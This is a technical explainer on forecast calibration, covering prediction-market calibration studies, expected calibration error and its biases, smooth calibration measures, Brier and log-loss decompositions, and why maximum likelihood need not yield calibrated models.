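Her curve crosses the diagonal at 50% only because her base rate is 50%. Overconfidence looks different when the event is rare. Suppose a forecaster says 5% on 900 days and 55% on another 100, and it rains on 60 of the 5% days (6.7%) and 40 of the 55% days (40%). Her forecasts are too spread out, but they aren't too high overall, since they average 10%, the same as the base rate. They seem too high on the plot because one point is almost on the diagonal and the other is far below it, but lowering all of them would make the 5% forecasts worse.

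### When the horizontal axis shows confidence

So far, the forecast has been the probability of "yes", so overconfidence puts points above the diagonal at low forecasts and below it at high ones. Many plots of classifiers and language models instead show the probability the model assigns to its top answer, in which case overconfidence always puts points below the diagonal.

The previous section counted the 10% and 90% forecasts in the 200-forecast record together, as 90% confidence. Doing the same with the 30% and 70% forecasts folds the whole scale in half:

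| Confidence in the likelier answer | Number of forecasts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 80 | 52 | 65% |
| 90% | 100 | 84 | 84% |

The points that lay above the diagonal at 10% and 30% have merged with those below it at 90% and 70%. Someone who knows only confidence plots might see the points above the diagonal at the low end of the original curve and wrongly call the forecaster underconfident there.

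Folding can also hide a bias almost completely. The forecaster in the table whose probabilities are always too low is right 82% of the time when she says 70%. When she says 30%, she favours "no" and is right only 54% of the time. If she says 30% as often as 70%, a confidence plot averages the two and shows her right 68% of the time at 70% confidence, which looks close to perfect. Plotting the probability of "yes" is therefore safer for yes/no events.

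### Weather forecasters, markets and AI systems

The classic near-perfect curve comes from American weather forecasters, whose rain probabilities Murphy and Winkler found to be reliable in 1977. These forecasters have unusually good conditions for learning because they answer the same question every day and can check the answer with a rain gauge soon afterwards. If it rains on only half the days a forecaster gave a 70% chance, she has hundreds of opportunities a year to adjust. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that two of the four solar-flare forecasters they compared overstated the risk, possibly in part because flare forecasters get far less practice with the event itself.

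Prediction markets cover a much wider range of questions, many of which come up only once. Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus in a study published in *PNAS* in October 2026. The forecasts covered twelve domains over ten years and were made hours to years ahead. According to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, events given a probability of $p$% happened about $p$% of the time overall, on all four platforms and in many of the domains.

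The abstract also mentions systematic errors in "highly consequential areas". According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the study, the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. The first three domains would therefore lie below the diagonal and elections above it. This means a market's price for the risk of a war is likely to be somewhat too high.

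Gilead's team also found, according to NEWSru.co.il, that prices were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, and that later gains in accuracy came mostly from better separating the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Suppose 100 contracts all trade at 60% early on, and 60 of the events eventually happen. Later, 60 of the contracts trade at 90%, and 54 of those events happen, while the other 40 trade at 15%, and 6 of those events happen. The prices are perfectly calibrated both times, but the Brier score falls from 0.24 to about 0.11.

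Early calibration is weak evidence that people can foresee much, because a forecaster who knew only the base rate would also be calibrated from the first day. The preprint *The knowability of the future* concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract drops that sentence and makes the better, narrower claim that the forecasts contain meaningful information about uncertainty.

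Le's analysis of 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, which the previous section used to show the effect of timing, gives a less reassuring picture. He estimated the slope $b$ separately for six domains and nine lengths of time before the close. These are some of his figures for Kalshi:

| Domain | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to 1 week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
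| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%. In politics, a price of 70 cents about a week before the close corresponds to a probability of roughly 83%. Sports prices are close to calibrated up to about a week before the close, but more than a month before it they are as compressed toward 50% as political ones. Le calls underconfidence about the distant future universal, but his table has an exception in entertainment, where the slope is 0.96.

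The weather prices in the table are less well calibrated than the professional forecasters' probabilities. In the last hour, a weather contract at 90 cents pays out only about 82% of the time. Le suggests that traders overreact to the latest forecast and forget how rarely these events happen (only 24% of the weather contracts ended in "yes"). That is plausible, but his data cover only prices and outcomes, not what the traders had read.

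Le suggests that in political markets, committed supporters of both sides place large bets that offset each other and keep the price near the middle. One piece of evidence is that the slope on Kalshi was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. On Polymarket, the gap between large and small trades was only 0.11 and could easily have been chance. Even the Kalshi gap is less certain than one would expect from the number of trades, because many trades share one outcome. The 95% interval for the gap was 0.29 to 0.75 when Le resampled individual trades, but 0.13 to 1.29 when he resampled whole markets to account for this.

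Whole markets can be linked too. Hundreds of contracts may depend on a single presidential election, and if the favourites win, their prices all look too low in hindsight. The slopes for contracts on the US Electoral College were among the highest, between 1.53 and 2.87. But Le also found slopes above 1 for races for governor and for mayor of New York, and an average of 1.31 for politics on Polymarket, so the direction of the error seems fairly reliable. Its size at the next election is much harder to predict, and a trader who stretched every political price by a factor of 1.83 would be relying on a small number of past campaigns.

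The mix of contracts probably explains part of why Gilead's team found good calibration on the same exchanges. Crypto, sports and finance made up about 81% of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data, and their slopes are mostly near 1 until a week before the close. Politics made up 3%, so a curve that pooled all the contracts could lie close to the diagonal even if the political prices were badly miscalibrated. The units also differ, since Gilead's team counted contracts and questions while Le counted trades.

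Gilead and Le also measured different errors. Gilead measured whether prices were too high or too low, which $a$ captures in the equation, while Le concentrated on the slope $b$. Compression toward 50% makes prices below 50% too high. Markets on conflict and technology are often about whether something unusual will happen by a deadline, so most of their prices are presumably low, and compression alone might explain why they overestimate.

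The findings on elections are harder to reconcile. Only 40% of political contracts on Kalshi and 31% on Polymarket ended in "yes", so compression should make election outcomes look overestimated as well, but Gilead's team found the reverse. Le's political category includes government policy as well as elections, which may explain some of the difference, but for now it would be unwise to correct an election price using either result alone.

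*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026), an analysis of a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, reports that AI forecasting systems have nearly caught up with skilled people. This accuracy doesn't show whether the systems are calibrated, because a system can do well by separating likely events from unlikely ones, even if the events it gives an 80% chance happen 90% of the time.

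Some developers correct the probabilities before reporting them. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news, uses a supervising AI agent to reconcile several forecasts of the same event, and then applies statistical calibration to counter the biases of language models. A calibration curve for such a system describes the entire process. The language model inside it may have a very different curve, so a good curve for the system is no reason to trust a probability obtained by asking the same model directly.

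### What a good curve leaves out

A more refined forecaster could beat the forecasts in Gilead's study, even though they match the observed frequencies so closely that Tabarrok writes "Can't beat that." *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), the prediction-market company's own report, covers 1,141 markets over twelve years and finds an average gap of less than 1 percentage point between forecast and frequency. Hypermind's skill score, which measures how far its Brier score improves on chance, is 45.6%, where a perfect forecaster would score 100%. Since the calibration error is so small, most of the shortfall from 100% must come from a lack of refinement.

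If each of the 1,141 markets supplied one price, and the prices were spread evenly over twenty bins, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4 points even if the prices were perfectly calibrated. A gap below 1 point therefore probably depends on using many prices per market, or on most prices lying near 0% or 100%, where chance produces smaller gaps.

A good curve can also hide large errors that cancel. The numbers below are invented, but the errors run in the directions that Gilead's team reported. A platform has 200 contracts on elections and 200 on conflicts, with half of each priced at 30% and half at 70%:

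| Price | Election events that happened | Conflict events that happened | All events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| 70% | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 140 of 200 (70%) |

The pooled curve is perfect even though every price is wrong by 10 points. Collecting more contracts of the same kinds would not reveal the two errors, because they would still cancel. Only a separate curve for each kind would show them. An aid agency that prepares for conflicts would overestimate the danger every time, and the accuracy of the pooled curve would give it false confidence in those estimates.

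Le found a real case in Kalshi's political markets, where a combined slope near 1 hid very different slopes for different groups of markets. Between one and three hours before the close, the slope for politics was 0.93, which looks close to calibrated and is far below the political slopes at other times. Most of these trades were in markets on the Trump administration, which had a slope of 1.08. The Electoral College markets had a slope of 1.81, and a small group on the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, meaning that higher prices went with slightly less frequent events. Le thinks the Biden markets were thinly traded and had stale prices.

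The natural response is to demand calibration within each group as well as overall. This is called *multicalibration*. Choose a list of groups, which may overlap, such as women, people over 60 and patients with diabetes. The forecasts are multicalibrated if

$$E[\,y \mid f(x)=v,\ x \in g\,] = v$$

for every group $g$ on the list and every forecast $v$ used in that group. The only change from ordinary calibration is the condition $x \in g$, which restricts the average to members of the group. In practice, analysts accept a small error and ignore combinations of group and forecast that hardly ever occur.

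The list of groups determines how demanding multicalibration is. If the only group is "everyone", multicalibration is ordinary calibration. If the list has a separate group for every possible description $x$ of a case, the only forecast that passes is the true probability given everything the forecaster knows. Lists between these extremes require some refinement. Dawid's test from the first section, which uses only days after a wet day, is a check of this kind with a single group, and the forecaster who says 30% every morning fails it.

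Checking calibration within groups takes a lot of data. In the middle of the scale, a point on the curve needs about 100 cases for a standard error of 5 percentage points. A group with ten such points needs about 1,000 cases, and if its members make up 1% of the population, the whole data set needs about 100,000. Small groups are therefore the hardest to check, and their errors are also the easiest to miss in a pooled curve. These checks also cover only the groups that someone thought to list.

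A curve also describes calibration only on the kinds of question used to produce it. The diagnostic model at the start of this section was calibrated at one clinic and biased at the next, though the model had not changed. Similarly, a prediction market's good record on elections or share prices is not evidence that it can forecast measles. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) reports that markets on influenza and measles did worse than simple statistical baselines. Traders choose whether to take part, and few have any training in epidemiology.

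A curve also can't confirm a single forecast or be discredited by a single outcome. Before voting began in Israel's October 2026 election, Polymarket gave Gadi Eisenkot a 56% chance of becoming prime minister and Benjamin Netanyahu 27.5%. The first exit polls then put Netanyahu ahead, and Israelinfo's *Миллионы долларов за ночь* declared that Polymarket had failed. *פעמיים בשלושה ימים* ("Twice in Three Days"; Padova, 2026) notes that Lula had won in Brazil three days earlier, after the same exchange had favoured Bolsonaro.

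But a candidate with a 56% chance loses 44% of the time. If the market had been badly wrong and Eisenkot's true chance was only 28%, he would lose 72% of the time. A defeat is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under a bad price as under a good one, which makes it very weak evidence against the market. Two upsets in three days are slightly stronger evidence, but newspapers write about the elections that markets get wrong, and a calibration curve has to include all the others.

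## How can miscalibration be put into one number, and how far can the number be trusted?

The most widely used number for miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency over the bins of a calibration curve, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_k - \bar y_k \rvert .$$

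In the 200-forecast record, the gaps are 6, 5, 0, 5 and 6 percentage points, so

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{50(0.06) + 40(0.05) + 20(0) + 40(0.05) + 50(0.06)}{200} = 0.05 .$$

An average gap of 5 points, or a score of 0.05, is weak evidence that the forecaster is miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the same 200 forecasts would score about 0.048 on average, and about half of such forecasters would score 0.05 or worse.

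Chance pushes some observed frequencies above the forecasts and others below. ECE uses the absolute values of these gaps, so they add up instead of cancelling. In a calibrated bin, the average absolute gap is about 0.8 standard errors. For this record, that is about 3 points at 10% and 90%, 6 points at 30% and 70%, and 9 points at 50%, with a weighted average of 4.8 points. This noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to about half a point would take 20,000 forecasts.

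### Noise and hidden error

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias for realistic models. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence levels were distributed like those of a real image classifier, drew 200 predictions at a time, and repeated this a million times. With the customary 15 bins of equal width, the model systematically appeared to have a large calibration error. (They averaged squared gaps and took the square root, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.)

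In another of their simulations, detecting a true error of 2 points required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, because image classifiers are so often nearly certain that most cases fall into the top equal-width bin, leaving only a few in the others.

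The bias can also lead engineers to choose the wrong method for correcting a model's probabilities. Roelofs and colleagues compared three such methods on ten image classifiers, using smooth curves fitted to each model's results to judge which was best. The usual 15-bin measure identified the best method for only three classifiers, while their own measure identified it for seven. Their measure keeps adding equal-size bins for as long as the observed frequencies rise from each bin to the next.

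Binning can also make the measured error too low, because forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low cancel within a bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that anyone estimating ECE has to account for both this cancellation and sampling noise. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. They also showed that, for any choice of bins, a model with continuous forecasts can have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49, because its forecasts are far too high for half the cases in each bin and far too low for the other half.

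Kumar and colleagues then measured the calibration error of an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins. More bins also add noise, so the rise alone doesn't prove that error was hidden with 15 bins. With $B$ bins and $n$ cases, noise adds at most $B/(4n)$ to the average squared gap. For the 25,000 images in their test, that limit is 0.00015 with 15 bins. With 100 bins it is 0.001, which could make a perfectly calibrated model look about 3 percentage points off.

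One remedy, which came from meteorology, is to subtract an estimate of the noise from each squared gap:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left[(\bar p_k - \bar y_k)^2 - \frac{\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)}{n_k - 1}\right].$$

Kumar and colleagues proved that this estimator needs a number of cases proportional to $\sqrt{B}$, compared with $B$ for the uncorrected one. In the 200-forecast record, subtracting the estimated noise of 0.0050 from the average squared gap of 0.0028 leaves −0.0022. A true squared error can't be negative, so this result suggests that the gaps are no larger than chance would produce.

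Subtracting the noise does not fix cancellation inside the bins, and no method can fix it completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that if a model's forecasts can take any value near 50%, then for any method of estimating the average squared gap, there are situations in which the estimate is wrong by about 0.125 or more on average, however large the sample. A squared gap of 0.125 corresponds to a gap of about 35 percentage points. Each exact forecast may occur only once, so the data cannot rule out a true curve that jumps up and down between neighboring values.

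In practice, curves are rarely that wild, and Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure without bins that works well when they aren't. Sort the cases by forecast, subtract each forecast from its outcome, multiply each result by the next one, and average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i - p_i)(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1}).$$

If the forecaster is calibrated, each difference between outcome and forecast averages zero whatever its neighbor's value, so the products of neighboring differences also average zero. If events with forecasts near some value happen 5 percentage points more often than predicted, neighboring differences both average 0.05 and their product averages 0.0025, which is the squared gap.

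Suppose a model's forecasts are alternately 20 percentage points too low and 20 too high, in 25 full cycles across its range. The true average squared gap is 0.04. A ten-bin estimate can capture at most 0.016 of this, even with unlimited data, while the new measure averages at least 0.036 with 5,000 cases. In tests on four models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, the new measure followed the reference value closely for all four, while the ten-bin estimate worked for two and was unreliable for the other two.

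*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates calibration error from how much a forecaster can improve her score by correcting her forecasts. With a suitable score, the largest possible improvement equals the calibration error. The method fits a correction on four fifths of the data, measures the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been held out once. A poor correction can only make the improvement smaller, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true calibration error.

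The test of V-ECE used forecasts from 176 real classifiers of yes/no outcomes, with new outcomes drawn from known calibration curves so that the true error was known. Most methods that fitted a curve and measured the gaps on the same data overestimated ECE in 69% to 98% of the trials. The versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%. The main version typically recovered 84% of the true error, a good result given that the median true ECE was only 0.012.

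### Testing the slope

None of these estimates uses the pattern in the 200-forecast record, where every nonzero gap is in the direction of overconfidence. A test of the slope $b$ in Le's logit equation does. To test whether the slope is 1, as it is for a calibrated forecaster, compute

$$z = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,\text{logit}(p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\text{logit}(p_i)^2}} .$$

The numerator is negative when unlikely events happen too often and likely ones too rarely. For the 10% forecasts, there were 3 more events than the 5 expected, and multiplying 3 by the logit of −2.20 gives −6.6. The 30% forecasts give −1.7, the 50% forecasts give 0, and the 70% and 90% forecasts give −1.7 and −6.6. The total is −16.6 and the denominator is 7.45, so $z$ is about −2.2. A calibrated forecaster would get a $z$ at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 2.6% of the time.

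A bin-by-bin chi-squared test finds nothing unusual in the same data. It divides each gap by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up:

$$2.0 + 0.48 + 0 + 0.48 + 2.0 \approx 4.95 .$$

With five bins, a calibrated forecaster's total averages 5 by chance and exceeds 4.95 about 42% of the time, so 4.95 is an ordinary total for five unrelated gaps. But the square of the slope statistic is also about 4.95, which means that almost all of the discrepancy lies in the slope. The square of a single $z$ averages only 1 by chance, so 4.95 is unusually large for the slope.

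The slope test gains this sensitivity by looking for one kind of miscalibration, so it can miss others. Detecting probabilities that are all too high requires a test of the equation's constant, $a$, which can be done by comparing the total number of events with the total forecast. (Both are exactly 100 in this record.) A curve that wiggles around the diagonal could pass both tests. An analyst should choose the test before seeing the curve, because almost any set of gaps has some pattern that looks significant afterwards.

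Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that the result of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, the best-known bin-based test for logistic regression, is as sensitive to the choice of bins as a binned curve. The slope test avoids this problem because it doesn't use bins.

### Splitting the Brier score and log loss

A proper score measures calibration and refinement together, and it is possible to separate them exactly. Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability $p_k$ to a group of cases, and a share $\bar y_k$ of the events happen. The average squared error in the group is

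$$\bar y_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-\bar y_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - \bar y_k)^2 + \bar y_k(1-\bar y_k).$$

The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is the error that would remain if the forecast were equal to the observed frequency. With $\bar y$ for the overall base rate, the average of the second term over all groups is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate. This gives the decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

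$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

For the 200-forecast record, it is

$$0.0028 - 0.0668 + 0.25 = 0.186 .$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. Resolution is how much the forecaster in our example gains by separating likely events from unlikely ones, and reliability is how much she loses through miscalibration. Despite the name, a higher reliability term means worse calibration. Even if all her gaps were real, removing them would improve her score only from 0.186 to 0.183. She would gain far more from better information about which events will happen.

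Log loss splits in the same way. In each group, it is

$$-\bar y_k\ln p_k-(1-\bar y_k)\ln(1-p_k) = \text{KL}(\bar y_k\,\|\,p_k) + H(\bar y_k),$$

where

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}, \qquad H(q) = -q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from stating $p$ when the frequency is $q$. The second is the entropy, the log loss that remains when $p = q$. Averaged over the record, the first term (calibration) is 0.011 and the second (refinement) is 0.548, for a total log loss of 0.559. Berta and colleagues use Jochen Bröcker's general result that every proper score splits into an expected divergence and an expected entropy.

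The Brier score and log loss can weight the same calibration error differently. Suppose a forecaster says 0.1% for events that happen 1% of the time. This error of 0.9 percentage points adds as much to the Brier score as a forecast of 49.1% for events that happen 50% of the time. In log loss, the first error adds nearly 90 times as much as the second. An insurer of rare disasters should therefore rely more on the log-loss version, because a tenfold error in a small probability adds little to the Brier score or ECE.

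Murphy's formula gives misleading results when no two forecasts are the same. The eight forecasts used earlier to demonstrate the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm are all different, so every group has one case and a frequency of 0 or 1. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.20, a resolution of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.25. These values attribute the whole Brier score to miscalibration and imply perfect resolution. Binning the forecasts avoids this problem, but the three terms then no longer combine to give the exact Brier score, because the forecasts within a bin differ.

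The CORP method solves this by using the isotonic curve. Let $S$ be the forecaster's average score, $S_C$ her score after replacing each forecast with the curve's value, and $S_R$ the score of the constant base rate. Then

$$S = \underbrace{(S-S_C)}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(S_R-S_C)}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{S_R}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

For the eight forecasts, this is $0.054 - 0.104 + 0.25 = 0.20$. The equation is exact for any proper score, and Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that the first two terms are never negative. For the Brier score, the result is the same as Murphy's when a forecaster uses only a few values and the observed frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise, as in the 200-forecast record.

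The rain forecasts for Niamey show why the split is useful. The European ensemble had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. Its forecasts contained information, so discrimination lowered the score by 0.044, but miscalibration raised it by 0.066. A simple statistical model scored 0.206, with a miscalibration of 0.017 and a discrimination of 0.056. The ensemble's main problem was therefore miscalibration, which is easier to correct than a lack of information. The exact figures call for some caution, because the isotonic curve also fits the noise in the 92 outcomes, which makes the miscalibration look larger than it is.

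### When tiny changes make ECE jump

ECE can also change greatly when the forecasts barely change, and more data cannot fix this defect. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) demonstrate it in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* with two cases, which could be the always-wet odd days and always-dry even days from the first section. The forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, so her ECE is 0. If she instead says 49.9% on the dry days and 50.1% on the wet ones, it never rains after the first forecast and always rains after the second. Her ECE jumps to 0.499, although each forecast has changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

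The result depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. With an even number of equal-width bins, the border at 50% separates the two forecasts and the ECE is 0.499. With an odd number, both fall in the middle bin and the ECE is 0. A neural network can easily produce a milder version of this problem, because it gives almost every case a slightly different probability.

Błasiok and colleagues argue that a good measure should reflect the *distance from calibration*, the smallest average change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. In the example this distance is 0.001, since moving every forecast to 50% is enough. ECE is never smaller than the distance from calibration, but it can be hundreds of times larger.

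The distance itself is hard to compute, and it can depend on details of the cases that forecasts and outcomes don't reveal. A practical substitute is the *smooth calibration error*, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced in 2008:

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \max_{\eta}\; E\big[\eta(f(x))\,(y - f(x))\big].$$

The maximum is over all weight functions $\eta$ that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than their input, so that $\lvert\eta(u)-\eta(v)\rvert \le \lvert u-v\rvert$. Without this limit on the rate of change, the maximizing weight would be 1 wherever events happen more often than predicted and −1 wherever they happen less often, and the result would be ECE.

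In the two-case example, ECE uses a weight of −1 at 49.9% and 1 at 50.1%. A smooth weight can change by only 0.002 between those points, so the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005. Gopalan and Hu (2025) prove in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that if the forecasts move by an average of $d$, the smooth calibration error changes by at most $2d$, so it cannot jump as ECE does.

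Błasiok and colleagues showed that, up to constant factors, the smooth calibration error is at most the distance from calibration and at least its square. They also proved that no measure based only on forecasts and outcomes can guarantee a fundamentally closer match. The smooth calibration error is also closely tied to how much a smooth post-processing function could improve a model's expected Brier score on new cases, as Błasiok and colleagues proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*

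For the 200-forecast record, the best weight is $\eta(v) = 0.5 - v$, which gives a smooth calibration error of 0.016. This is not comparable with the ECE of 0.05, because the weights are mostly well below 1 in size. A constant weight of 1 or −1 is also allowed, so the smooth calibration error is at least the size of the average difference between outcomes and forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster making the same 200 forecasts, that difference would typically be about 0.022, so an error of 0.016 isn't evidence of miscalibration. Sampling noise still affects the smooth calibration error, even though smoothness prevents the jumps.

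Błasiok and Nakkiran's *SmoothECE* gives a number closer to the familiar scale. It smooths the differences between outcomes and forecasts with a bell curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, then adds up the absolute size of the result:

$$\int_0^1 \left\lvert\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\right\rvert dt .$$

According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, the software sets the width $\sigma$ so that the result equals $\sigma$. In the two-case example, SmoothECE is about 0.02. In the 200-forecast record it is 0.05, the same as ECE, because a bell curve of that width hardly mixes groups that are 20 points apart.

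In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022), Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues object that any choice of bin or smoothing width is a trade-off between statistical confidence and detail. They prefer to sort the cases by forecast and plot the running total of outcomes minus forecasts, which stays nearly flat if the forecaster is calibrated. In the 200-forecast record, the total is 3 after the 10% forecasts, 5 after the 30% and 50% forecasts, 3 again after the 70% forecasts and 0 at the end. Overconfidence makes the total rise and then fall like this, but chance alone would produce a peak of about 5 events.

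### Which measure suits which purpose?

The Brier score and log loss are the right choices for ranking or rewarding forecasters, because a forecaster can improve her ECE by being less informative. Someone who knows the true probabilities of the 200 events will have an average ECE of about 0.048 if she states them, but only about 0.022 if she says 50% every time. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that always stating the base rate also scores better than stating the true probabilities on the smooth calibration error and other existing measures.

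A forecaster who makes predictions one after another can do even better by cheating. Suppose she has said 50% for 100 coin tosses, and 55 came up heads. If she then says 50% for ten later events that she knows won't happen, her record becomes 55 out of 110, which is exactly 50%. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that this kind of strategy can reduce ECE to zero, while an honest forecaster's ECE still includes sampling error. For forecasts made in a single batch, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that a squared version of the binned error removes the incentive to misreport, as long as the outcomes don't influence the choice of bins.

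With a few hundred cases, the slope test is the best first test of whether a forecaster is miscalibrated at all. With many thousands, a more general test such as Chatterjee and Barber's is worth adding, because it can detect miscalibration whatever the curve's shape.

ECE is most useful for describing the size of the error once there is enough data to measure it. It also puts an upper limit on the harm to people who act on the forecasts. Gopalan and Hu describe the *calibration decision loss*, the most that anyone could lose on average by taking the forecasts at face value instead of correcting them. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, this loss is at most twice the ECE and at least its square. If the observed frequencies in the 200-forecast record were the true ones, nobody could lose more than 0.10 per decision on average.

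Most people would lose much less, and many would lose nothing. Suppose a precaution costs 0.12 and prevents a loss of 1, so it is worth taking when the risk is above 12%. A user who trusts the 10% forecasts skips the precaution, although the risk is 16%, and loses an average of 0.04 each time, or 0.01 averaged over all 200 cases. Someone whose threshold is 50% loses nothing, because every forecast is on the same side of 50% as the actual risk. If the decision is known in advance, this loss is more informative than any general measure of calibration.

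SmoothECE is the better choice for comparing models with continuous forecasts, because changing the number of bins in binned ECE can reverse the ranking. But SmoothECE does not measure refinement, even when its value is low. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that SmoothECE plots made it hard to choose between two methods of correcting a model, because the plots did not show how much refinement each method preserved.

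*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports calibration carefully. It gives the Brier score and ECE, checks the result with both equal-width and equal-size bins, and adds SmoothECE with 95% intervals from 1,000 resamples. It also warns that such an interval may not contain the estimate itself. This can happen because resampling adds more noise, which tends to increase the measured error. A simple extra safeguard is to simulate outcomes from the forecasts themselves and report the average ECE. For the 200-forecast record, that would mean reporting a simulated average of 0.048 alongside the measured ECE of 0.05.

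## Why does maximum likelihood not guarantee calibration, even with unlimited data?

People usually argue that maximum likelihood produces calibrated models because maximizing the likelihood means minimizing log loss. Log loss is a proper score, so its expected value is lowest when the predictions are the true probabilities. These are calibrated, so by this argument the model with the lowest log loss is calibrated too.

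Each step is correct, but the conclusion applies only to the predictor with the lowest log loss of all possible predictors. In practice, training chooses from a limited family of models, such as all logistic regressions on a given list of features. If no model in the family gives the true probabilities, the argument doesn't apply to the family's best model.

Unlimited data does not close this gap. As the sample grows, the log loss of a model $f$ settles at its expected value,

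$$E\big[H(q(x))\big] + E\big[\text{KL}(q(x)\,\|\,f(x))\big],$$

where $q(x)$ is the true probability for case $x$, and $H$ and KL are the entropy and divergence from the previous section. The first term is the same for every model. Maximum likelihood therefore converges on the member of the family with the smallest average divergence from the truth, a result that Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives for statistical models in general. The closest member of the family need not be calibrated.

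Log loss is also the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, and training minimizes only the sum. Training can therefore make a model less calibrated, as long as the refinement term falls by more than the calibration term rises.

The short argument has still been popular. Older editions of *Probability calibration*, a guide for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, described logistic regression as well calibrated "by default as it directly optimizes Log loss". In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok and colleagues quote this claim and give a counterexample.

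### A logistic regression that is miscalibrated

Suppose a clinic measures one number, $x$, in each patient, and half the patients are ill. Among healthy patients, $x$ is uniformly distributed between −3 and 1, and among ill patients, between −1 and 3. Everyone below −1 is therefore healthy and everyone above 1 is ill. Between −1 and 1 the two groups are equally common, so the true probability of illness is 50%.

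A logistic regression makes the logit a straight line, $\text{logit}\,f(x) = a + bx$. The two groups are mirror images, so the best $a$ is 0. The best slope $b$ satisfies $E[(y-f(x))\,x] = 0$, and its numerical solution is about 1.45.

| $x$ | Forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 0% |
| −0.9 | 21% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 50% |
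| 2 | 95% | 100% |

Half of all patients have a true probability of 50%, but the model's forecasts for them range from 19% to 81%. Its forecasts are too extreme for these patients and not extreme enough for everyone else. The average gap between the forecast and the true probability is about 12 percentage points. More data would not reduce this gap, because this is already the best model in the family for an unlimited number of patients.

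The family does contain a perfectly calibrated model. With a slope of 0, the forecast is 50% for everyone, and half of the patients are ill. But maximum likelihood rejects this model because its log loss is much worse:

| Model | Calibration term | Refinement term | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Best logistic regression | 0.078 | 0.347 | 0.424 |
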